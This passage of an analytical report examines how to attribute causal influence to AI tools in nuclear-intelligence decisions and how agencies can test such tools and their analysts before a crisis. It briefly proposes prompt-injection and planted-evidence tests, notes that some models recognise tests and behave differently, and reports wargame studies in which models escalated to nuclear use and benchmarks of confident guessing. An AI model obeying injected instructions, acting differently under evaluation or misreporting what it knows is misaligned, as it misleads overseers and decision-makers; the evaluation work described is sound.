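Suppose the president will order an air strike on the tunnel if he or she thinks the probability that it is an enrichment plant is above 50 per cent. No real president follows such a simple rule, but it makes the arithmetic clear. If the report moves the president's estimate from 20 to 55 per cent, it is decisive, because the president would not have ordered the strike without it. If the report moves the estimate from 60 to 75 per cent, it is not decisive, because the president would have ordered the strike anyway.

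Whether a report is decisive depends as much on the president's starting point as on the report's strength. Moving from 60 to 75 per cent doubles the odds, from 3:2 to 3:1. A report of the same strength would move a president from 40 to about 57 per cent, and would be decisive. A report that doubles the odds is decisive only for a president who starts above one-third and no higher than one-half. Whether a report was decisive or redundant therefore does not show how strong it was or whether it was right.

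A report that doesn't change whether the president orders a strike can still change when it happens and how large it is. At 60 per cent, the president might plan to bomb the tunnel entrance next week, after one more satellite pass. At 75 per cent, the president might destroy the whole site tonight. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, warn against rescuing the but-for test by adding details to the outcome, because with enough details anything can pass as a cause. If the harm is described as "the death of a man wearing a hat", the hat becomes one of its causes. An investigator can guard against this by writing down which decisions need explaining before looking at the evidence, and by including timing and scale only where they affected what happened next.

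"Without it" also needs a definition. Wright and Puppe give the example of a speeding driver. If he had not been driving ten miles an hour over the limit, he might have driven at the limit, or a little below it, or played golf instead. Without the AI-enriched report, the president might have had no report at all, or one that an analyst wrote by hand from the same material. Suppose the language model dropped the word "may" from a claim about centrifuges, and the president reached 55 per cent. A careful analyst would have kept the word, leaving the president at 45 per cent, so the model was decisive compared with that analyst. But if the agency would otherwise have given the job to a tired analyst who also dropped the word, the president would have reached 55 per cent either way, and the use of AI made no difference. Investigators should name the alternative they are using, and the most defensible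 choice is usually whatever the agency did before it bought the tool.

### When two reports would each have been enough

Now suppose the president's estimate starts at 20 per cent, and the president reads two reports, one AI-enriched and one that people wrote without AI from separate evidence. Either report alone would raise the estimate to 55 per cent, and together they raise it to about 86 per cent. If either report were removed, the president would still order the strike. By the but-for test, neither report caused the strike, although the president would not have ordered it without at least one of them.

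Legal scholars know the problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In 1985, Wright built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to propose a solution called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. Here, one such set consists of the president's 20 per cent starting estimate, the 50 per cent rule, the power to order a strike and the AI-enriched report. Without the report, the set is no longer enough to produce a strike, so the report was a cause. The same reasoning makes the human report a cause. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) adds that causes can work through a chain of such steps, which suits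 intelligence, where a filter affects an analyst, the analyst's report affects a briefing and the briefing affects the president.

Wright and Puppe, who developed the approach separately, disagree about one kind of case. Suppose a motion needs two votes. One member has two votes, another has one, and both vote in favour. Wright counts the single vote as a cause, because that vote and one of the other member's two would be enough to pass the motion. Puppe does not, because the other member's two votes were already enough. Similarly, the president who starts at 60 per cent has enough evidence for a strike before the AI-enriched report arrives. The three grades avoid this dispute by separating the judgement from the decision. The report contributed to the judgement, which would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent, but was not decisive for the strike.

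The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar result with equations in *Causes and Explanations*. Let *A* be 1 if the AI-enriched report reaches the president and 0 if it does not, define *H* the same way for the human report, and let *S* be 1 if the president orders a strike and 0 otherwise. Either report is enough to lead to a strike, so *S* = max(*A*, *H*). In the actual case all three are 1, and setting *A* to 0 leaves *S* at 1, so the AI-enriched report fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl allow the investigator to repeat the test with *H* set to 0. *S* then equals *A*, so the AI-enriched report counts as a cause. Further conditions in their definition exclude factors that played no part.

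*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule so that investigators may hold other variables only at their actual values. *H* can be held only at 1, so the strike disappears only if both reports are removed. The two reports together are then the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Being a cause or part of one is enough for the contributory grade. Halpern also shows that if the equations include a fire's intensity, and two sources made it more intense, each source becomes a full cause. He sees this as a strength of the definition, since people who include intensity presumably care about it. The same reasoning applies if the president would have ordered a smaller strike after reading only one report.

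The newer rule also handles reports that arrive one after the other. Suppose the president reads the AI-enriched report on Monday and orders the strike at once, and an equally persuasive human report arrives on Tuesday. Under the but-for test, Monday's report was not a cause, because Tuesday's would have led to a strike anyway. The newer rule holds fixed the fact that the president had not read Tuesday's report when giving the order. With that fact fixed, there would have been no strike without Monday's report, so the AI-enriched report was a cause and the human one was not. Courts likewise treat a fire as a cause of a house's destruction if it burns the house down before a second fire arrives.

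All this depends on which variables the investigator includes in the equations. Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that if a model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, nobody using it can conclude that smoking was the cause. Similarly, an investigator who lists the reports that reached the president but leaves out the filter that selected their contents cannot find that the filter mattered.

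### Degrees of responsibility

These theories treat causation as all or nothing, so a report that was nearly decisive counts the same as one among fifty. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A factor that was not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five supporters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

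With two sufficient reports, the investigator has to remove one other report before the AI-enriched one becomes decisive, so *k* is 1 and the degree is 1/2. This does not mean that AI made half the decision, because degrees are not shares. The eleven voters' degrees, for example, add up to 11/6. "Responsibility" here is a causal term. Chockler and Halpern leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, and who should answer for a bad decision is a separate, legal question.

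The scale is particularly useful when agencies share a model. Suppose three agencies each send the president a report that triples the odds of an enrichment plant. One report raises the president's estimate from 20 per cent to 43, two raise it to 69 and three to 87. Any two are enough for a strike, so no single report is decisive, and each has a degree of 1/2. But if all three agencies copied their finding from one model, and would have reported nothing without it, then removing the model removes all three reports, the estimate falls back to 20 per cent and there is no strike. An investigator who tested only the reports would miss that the model was decisive.

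An investigator often will not know exactly what happened. Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. They call the result "blame" when the probabilities reflect the beliefs of the person who acted, but the same calculation works for an investigator with incomplete records. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the president read only the AI-enriched report, a 30 per cent chance that the president read both reports, and a 10 per cent chance that the president read only the human one. AI's average degree of responsibility is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.75. Publishing the three possibilities and their probabilities would be better than publishing only the average, because the average would also be 0.75 if the degree of responsibility were equally likely to be 1 or 1/2, with no chance that AI was irrelevant.

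### Omissions, options, time and confidence

An AI filter can also influence a decision by rejecting an item, so that nobody reads it. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to a result because a process that would have prevented the result fails. Suppose the filter rejects the intercept in which an engineer calls the tunnel a pumping station, and that reading it would have lowered the president's estimate from 55 to 30 per cent. The omission is decisive if the intercept would otherwise have reached the analyst and then the president.

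That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the tool's effect depends on what it is compared with. An analyst with 10,000 unread items and no filter would probably have missed the intercept too, so the tool may have done no harm relative to having no filter. Compared with a filter that worked properly, its error was decisive. Both findings are worth reporting, because the first bears on whether to use a filter and the second on whether to fix this one.

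Investigators also need to limit which omissions count, since every tool leaves out almost everything. Courts usually hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm only in special circumstances, such as when they had undertaken to help. Similarly, an investigator could count only omissions of items that the agency had set up the tool to pass on. Items can also be lost for reasons other than AI. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site never reached commanders because the software that held it had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

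Sometimes either of two omissions would have been enough to keep an intercept from analysts, as when a filter rejects one that no linguist had time to translate. Courts mostly impose no liability in such situations, unlike in the two-fires case. An investigator should still record both failures, because an agency that repaired only the filter would lose the next intercept for lack of a linguist's time.

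AI can also influence a decision by leaving out an option. If a drafting tool lists an air strike, sanctions and doing nothing, but not a demand for inspections, the president may choose the strike even though the estimate of what the tunnel is hasn't changed. To call the omission decisive, the investigator would need evidence that the president would have chosen inspections if that option had been listed, such as a similar choice in an earlier crisis. If the tool's list replaced one from human planners that included inspections, that would at least show that AI narrowed the choice.

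An AI tool can influence a decision by changing how soon a report is ready, even if the report's content stays the same. An AI-enriched report that is ready in an hour instead of a day may leave time to check the site again, or it may lead the president to decide before a dissenting agency has replied. A tool that raises a false alarm also influences the decision if analysts spend six hours of a twelve-hour crisis disproving it, even though everyone rejects the tool's output.

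Finally, AI can make an official more confident in a view that does not change. President Bush recalled refusing to bomb the Syrian reactor because of a low confidence rating, so a tool that raised such a rating could change a decision without changing the stated likelihood. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that showed people an AI system's prediction and its explanation in separate stages, because an explanation may raise people's confidence more than it improves their decisions. Investigators should likewise record likelihood and confidence separately, before and after the official saw the AI output.

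### Influence on a leader's mind

A sceptic could object that much of this is impossible to measure. Presidents rarely state a probability, let alone write one down before reading a report. Afterwards they may misremember what persuaded them, or have reasons to blame the AI or deny relying on it.

Much of AI's influence can be traced outside people's private thoughts, though the objection is largely right about the thoughts themselves. An investigator can compare a summary with its sources and a draft with the version that followed. Analysts and advisers state estimates aloud and in writing, and other people act on those statements whether or not the speaker privately believes them. If an adviser's written estimate rose from 20 to 55 per cent an hour after an AI-enriched report arrived, and nothing else arrived in that hour, that is good evidence that AI contributed to the adviser's judgement.

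Comparing a person's estimates before and after AI advice can show influence only if someone recorded the first estimate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes how researchers measure reliance on AI advice in experiments. They record a person's decision before and after the advice and check whether it changed. When the first decision already agrees with the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the advice. This is a serious gap for intelligence, because a report will often confirm what a president already suspects. Confidence ratings may reveal some of the influence in such cases, but not all of it.

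Even without a recorded estimate of the president's initial belief, an investigator can work out when a report could have been decisive. Suppose tests suggest that a report of this kind roughly doubles a reader's odds, and assume the president would act once the probability passed one-half. The report can then have been decisive only if the president's initial probability was between about one-third and one-half. Minutes of earlier meetings, or a refusal to act the week before, may show whether that is plausible. The investigator would then report a probability that AI was decisive, along with the assumed threshold.

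## Testing the tools before a crisis

An investigator who suspects that a language model dropped a caveat from a report will want to know how often that model drops caveats. The agency can measure this before a crisis, when it has months to test the tool on cases whose answers it already knows. It can then fix the tool or decide against using it, and if something goes wrong later, it can compare events with the test results.

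The agency should test the complete system its analysts will use, including the search software, the files it can reach and the developers' instructions to the model. A model set up this way may behave differently from the same model on its own, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Public test results can help an agency reject a poor model, but they are not enough to approve a finished tool.

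### Past cases with known answers

The main measure for a filter is recall, the share of relevant items it passes. An agency can measure this by running the files from an old investigation, in which it now knows that a state was building an enrichment plant, through the filter as if they had just arrived. The agency also has to count the irrelevant items that pass, because a filter that passes everything has perfect recall.

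Recall gives every item equal weight, although missing the one intercept in which an engineer calls the tunnel a pumping station is much worse than missing a fifth photograph of the same truck. Before the test, testers can mark the items whose absence would change an analyst's judgement. The filter fails if it loses any of these, whatever its overall score.

Famous cases make poor tests because a language model was probably trained on accounts of how they ended. If testers give it the 2007 reporting on the Syrian building, it may identify the reactor from its training data rather than from the reporting. Cases that the agency never made public are better, as are old files in which testers have changed the names, places and dates. But if everyone overlooked an item at the time, nobody will have marked it as relevant in the old files, so the filter loses no points for overlooking it too. Testers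 can look for such items in a random sample of what the filter rejects, though they need a very large sample to find rare ones.

The agency should also test how well the filter detects kinds of sites that were not in its training data. Its developers can train a copy without any cases in which a state hid a plant in a warehouse, then test the copy on those cases. If recall falls from 95 to 60 per cent, the agency has a rough idea of how the filter would perform on another unfamiliar kind of site.

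A tool that assesses what a site is for needs to be tested both on cases where the suspicion was right and on cases where it was wrong. A tool that called every suspicious building a nuclear site would do perfectly on Syria in 2007 and badly on Iraq in 2003. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each case, testers take the tool's probability, subtract 1 if the suspicion was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. A tool that said 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the site was nuclear and 0.64 if it was not, so lower is better. A tool that averages above 0.25 does worse than one that answers 50 per cent every time. Where the original analysts wrote down their own estimates, the agency can score those too and see whether the tool would have done better.

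### Caveats, probability words and citations

Testers mark every caveat in the source text, such as a "may", a note that a source is untested or another agency's dissent, and count how many appear in the summary. Du and colleagues used much the same method on hospital notes. Caveats that the model adds also count as errors, because hedging a confirmed fact misinforms the reader too.

A more sensitive test uses pairs of documents that differ by one caveat. For example, testers take a report with the sentence "The tunnel houses centrifuges" and change "houses" to "may house" in a copy. If the tool summarizes both versions the same way, the caveat has not affected what the official reads. A few hundred such pairs would show which kinds of caveat the tool tends to lose.

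Probability words need a separate test, because a model has to read them in its sources as well as write them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate the probability expressed by each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to rate the rest as more probable. The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent on average and people at about 37.

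"Possible" is not one of the standard terms for likelihood in US intelligence, but it is common in raw reporting. A model that reads it as 51 per cent could turn a "possible centrifuge hall" into a "roughly even chance" of one, which means 45 to 55 per cent on the US scale. Petridis and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a claim they already rated as true. People did this much less. Testers should therefore attach "likely" to some claims that the model would already rate as probable, such as a nuclear-armed state testing a missile, and to some that it would not.

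The same study includes a round-trip test that an agency could copy. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word to match it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Four small models had average errors of more than 25 points, worse than if they had answered "50" every time. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rose from 4.6 points for the full-sized model to 9.0 for a "mini" version and 26.8 for a "nano" one. An agency that switches to a smaller model to get faster answers in a crisis could lose a good deal of accuracy on this task without noticing.

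For intelligence work, testers would use the official ranges. A model that starts from 70 per cent should write "likely", and should then interpret "likely" as between 55 and 80 per cent. It fails if the word or the number falls in a neighbouring range. In the study, asking a model to explain its answer usually made its numbers steadier but didn't remove the upward bias.

Checking citations is slow but simple. A tester reads only the cited passage and decides whether it supports the tool's sentence. The agency can then report what share of the tool's claims have citations and what share of those citations support the claims. A typical failure is a citation to a genuine report that mentions the tunnel but not centrifuges. Averages can make such failures look minor. A legal benchmark described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) instead gives a score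 of zero to any piece of work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. That rule seems right for a page that a president will read.

### Repeated runs

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Testers can put each question to the tool five times, in fresh sessions, and count the questions on which all five answers agree. They should also reorder the documents and reword the question, since neither should change the judgement. If a tool rates a tunnel as "likely" to be an enrichment plant in three runs and "unlikely" in two, an analyst who asks once will get one of those answers without knowing the other was possible.

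Some commercial tests already repeat each question. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, includes a data-analysis test that gives credit for a question only if the model is right on all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed this on 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, according to company figures in IBTimes UK. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5 per cent if it always failed on the same questions, or about 91 per cent if every question were equally likely to go wrong (0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62). Repeating a question can reveal occasional errors, but not those the model makes every time.

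### Missing and planted evidence

Intelligence files often do not contain the answer to an analyst's question. To check how a tool handles this, testers take a question that a single document settles, remove that document and ask the tool the question. The tool should reply that the files do not settle it, rather than give a confident answer or cite a report that does not exist.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of not knowing. In October 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum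 effort setting.

Astra's rate of 59 per cent is the share of false answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59 per cent would give about 24 false answers to the other 40, and one with a rate of 4 per cent would give one or two. A model can reach a rate of zero by declining to answer anything, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The questions test a model's recall, but an intelligence tool would usually have documents to search, so an agency would have to measure guessing again with its own files.

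An intelligence agency should be wary of developers' figures. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, the company cut the hallucination rate on its launch page from 4.2 to 2 per cent, according to archived copies examined by Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's hallucination rate at 51 per cent. The two tests evidently measured different things, and an agency that saw only the 2 per cent figure would have badly misjudged how the model behaves when it doesn't know an answer.

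An adversary may also plant evidence. Testers can add a forged message to the files, mark its source as unreliable and see how far the tool's estimate moves. They can add twenty copies of one rumour, which should count for no more than a single copy. They should also try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction to the model in a document. The instruction might be to describe the site as a water project, and the tool fails the test if it follows it. The test set also needs some genuine reports that contradict everything else in the file, because a tool that treats every surprising report as a forgery would be no use for warning.

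### Leaning towards escalation

Researchers have mostly tested whether models lean towards escalation by asking them to play national leaders. Jensen and colleagues describe an early study from 2024, by Rivera and colleagues, in which most of the models escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are now long out of date. Two studies from 2026 used newer models, which also now have successors.

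In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

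Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but only once because a model chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

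The rules explain some of this, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained ground and a big enough lead won the game. But GPT-5.2 mostly held back under the same rules when it had no deadline, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. There were only 21 games, and no human players for comparison.

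Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice on single decisions instead of having them play out a crisis. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

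In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The average share of nuclear recommendations, counting both threats and use, was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option raised the share by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant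 change.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs on 72 per cent of the prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

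The study includes no answers from human experts, so it cannot show whether the models were more or less aggressive than people would have been. The fixed options may also have distorted the results. In a small follow-up, the models could reject every option and propose something else. They did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of other answers, often to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

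Both studies tested GPT-5.2. As a player facing a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game, but as an adviser it hardly ever recommended them. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Still, the contrast suggests that the role and the rules matter a great deal, and that neither study gives a fixed "escalation rate" for the model.

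Neither study tested how well models summarise. The models received a short account of the facts and chose an action, whereas a summarising tool receives hundreds of reports and has to leave most of it out. A model's willingness to threaten nuclear war in a game may therefore not predict whether it keeps the caveats in a summary. The results are more relevant to tools that draft options. Since no model in Payne's games made a concession, testers should check whether a drafting tool leaves concessions off the list it prepares for a president.

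The models' forecasts in Payne's games are closer to intelligence work than their moves are. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, and Gemini overestimated it. But in one game Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2, which had a record of restraint, would mount an all-out conventional effort, and GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. A warning tool that made this mistake would reassure a president just before an attack, so a test for bias has to check for both overestimates and underestimates of aggression.

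Testers could check a summarising tool directly by giving it a week of reporting on an adversary's missile force, with twenty signs of preparation for an attack and twenty equally important signs of an exercise. If its summaries keep an average of twelve alarming signs and six reassuring ones, the tool makes the week look more dangerous than it was. The testers would then change the name of the state, or add a deadline to the instructions, and see whether the balance shifts. Analysts should summarise the same reports for comparison, because people may also give alarming news more space.

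### Too few crises, and models that change

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and every publicly known warning of a large nuclear attack has been false. A tool that always answered "no attack" would therefore be right about every one of those warnings, but it would be useless. Agencies can't use these warnings to calculate a tool's recall, the share of real attacks it detects, because none of them was of a real attack. They can test the tool on fictional crises or on related events that are more common, such as conventional invasions, missile exercises and hidden nuclear plants. But these tests can't show how it would perform in a real nuclear crisis, when the reporting would probably be more contradictory than in any exercise and an adversary might be trying to deceive the tool.

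Secrecy makes testing harder still. The people who know a model best work for its developer and mostly cannot see the classified files, while outside researchers can see neither the files nor the test results. As a compromise, an agency could build unclassified cases with the same structure as its secret ones and test its tools on both sets. If tools that do well on one set also do well on the other, outsiders can do useful work with the unclassified cases.

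Later models may be trained on published cases and could then score well because they have memorized them. This does not always happen quickly. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models in October 2026, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on a scale from -100 to 100. An agency should still keep some cases that no supplier has seen, and compare each model's results on them with its results on published cases.

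An update to a model can make earlier test results out of date. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, against 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88 per cent in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and less than a year later Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent. These were improvements, but an update can also make a model worse at something nobody thought to check. The tests change too. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent does not show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did. To compare versions, an agency needs a fixed core of questions.

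The simplest protection is to keep using the version that passed and to repeat the tests before adopting another. But if a supplier finds a security flaw during a crisis, the agency may have to choose between a model with a known weakness and one it has not tested. In that case, a one-hour set of the most important tests would at least catch gross failures.

Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently when they do, so good results are weaker evidence than they appear. Partly for that reason, an agency should follow its tests with a shadow run, in which the tool works on live material alongside the analysts but decision-makers don't see its output. After six months, testers can compare the tool's output with the analysts' reports and with what turned out to be true. However, the results would come from ordinary weeks, when analysts had time to do their own work properly, so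 they may not show how the tool would affect analysis in a crisis.

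## Testing analysts and officials before a crisis

The harm a tool does depends on whether analysts catch its mistakes, as well as on how often it makes them. Even an accurate tool can do harm if analysts trust it so much that they stop checking for its rare mistakes. An agency therefore has to test people as well as software, by comparing analysts who use the tool with analysts who do the same work without it. Researchers have run a few such experiments on soldiers, officers and officials, mostly about conventional war or domestic politics. They have run more on members of the public.

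### With the tool and without it

The most direct method is to randomly assign analysts, alone or in teams, to two groups, give everyone the same files, question and deadline, and give only one group the AI tool. Both groups might receive a week of reporting on the hillside tunnel, adapted from an old case whose answer the agency knows, and write a judgement with a likelihood and a confidence rating. If analysts chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might all pick the tool, and the agency couldn't tell whether the tool had improved their reports. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly, so a large gap between the groups' results is probably due to the tool.

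*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment of this kind with serving soldiers in Germany. Each soldier had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles, some of them contradictory or irrelevant. Fourteen soldiers had a program with AI search, automatic summaries and labels for names and places. Fifteen had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions with no time limit, taking almost four hours on average. The researchers scored the soldiers' answers against the analysts' answers.

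The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and the others 11.5, according to an earlier version of the paper (2024). If the tool made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts', but its members were no more confident in their judgements, which is mildly reassuring given the fear that AI raises confidence faster than accuracy.

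The AI search tool did badly when the articles did not contain an answer. One question was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack. The answer was none, but the tool found a passage that seemed to fit and gave a wrong answer. It failed the experiment's other trick question in the same way.

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helped mainly with short factual questions and helped less as the information became more ambiguous. This limit would matter for nuclear intelligence, where most of the hard questions are ambiguous, but the evidence for it is weak. The AI group also scored higher on average on the ambiguous tasks. With so few soldiers, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The experiment also can't show which of the three AI functions helped, because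 every soldier in the AI group had all of them.

A crossover design needs fewer people. Each analyst works on two cases, one with the tool and one without, so the researchers can compare the same person's work under both conditions. Half the analysts use the tool first and half use it second. The researchers also vary which case is done with the tool, since one may be easier. The main weakness is that analysts carry over what they learn from the first case to the second. An analyst whose tool pointed out cooling units in the first case may look for them in the second without being told.

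An agency can also use a shadow run to test people. A few analysts, picked at random, use the tool on live reporting and write their own assessment, which goes to the researchers instead of the president. Comparing this assessment with the official one shows how the tool affects work on current, untidy material, without putting a real decision at risk. But the shadow analysts know that nobody will act on what they write, so they may take less care. The correct answer may also stay unknown for years.

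### Estimates written before the AI's answer

Comparing groups gives an average effect but does not show which analysts changed their minds. To find that out, researchers need to record each analyst's estimate just before the AI output appears, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were. An analyst whose estimate rose from 20 to 60 per cent after reading an AI summary may sincerely recall starting at 45.

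Writing an estimate first may also protect the analyst from anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. Hughes and colleagues warn of this and give an example in which an AI-enriched report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay alarmed even after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower. An analyst who has already written down an estimate of 20 per cent at least has their own starting point.

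*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind in a security setting, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. In some rounds they received no advice. In the rest, they received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer.

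How often people switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so a switch could be right or wrong. The rates therefore measure how readily people followed AI, but not how much of that was automation bias.

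In a later experiment that looked at errors directly, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all the easier trials, including ones in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the researchers estimate that about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public followed the AI when it was wrong.

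The cadets' military training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it because the cadets had also chosen a military career and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people were more inclined to distrust good advice than to accept bad advice. The true rate of rejection is probably much lower, which casts doubt on this conclusion. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which comes to roughly 519 trials with advice for the whole group. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

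People who record a first estimate before seeing the AI's answer may defend that estimate afterward. In ordinary work, analysts often see the AI's answer before forming any view, so experiments that ask for a first estimate may understate how much AI sways people. Researchers can check this by asking a randomly chosen half of the participants for a first estimate and comparing the two halves' final answers.

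### Seeded errors

Researchers can test whether analysts check an AI tool's work by planting mistakes in it. They might take an accurate summary, change "may house centrifuges" to "houses centrifuges", and give it to analysts along with the source documents. The share of analysts who report the change measures how carefully they check. If other analysts are told that a colleague wrote the same summary, the difference between the two groups shows whether people check a machine's work less carefully than a person's.

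The aircraft experiments tested whether people follow bad advice, but could not test whether people fail to act because a machine gave no alert, which is the more likely harm from a filter. Researchers can also use a seeded error to test this. They remove the intercept about the pumping station from the filter's output, leave it in the wider files and see who looks for it.

The main weakness of planting errors is that people who expect them look harder for them. If testers plant one in every second summary, analysts will soon check everything, and the agency will overestimate how careful they normally are. Planting errors rarely is more realistic, but the test then takes much longer. Someone outside the test also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before any report leaves the agency, because one that reached a president could mislead him or her.

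### How many people a test needs

Suppose analysts catch 40 per cent of seeded errors in AI summaries, and the agency hopes that a training course will raise this to 60 per cent. It plans to train one group, leave another untrained and compare them. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that does not exist, and want an 80 per cent chance, called power, of detecting one that does. If each analyst faces one error, the number needed in each group is about

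*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

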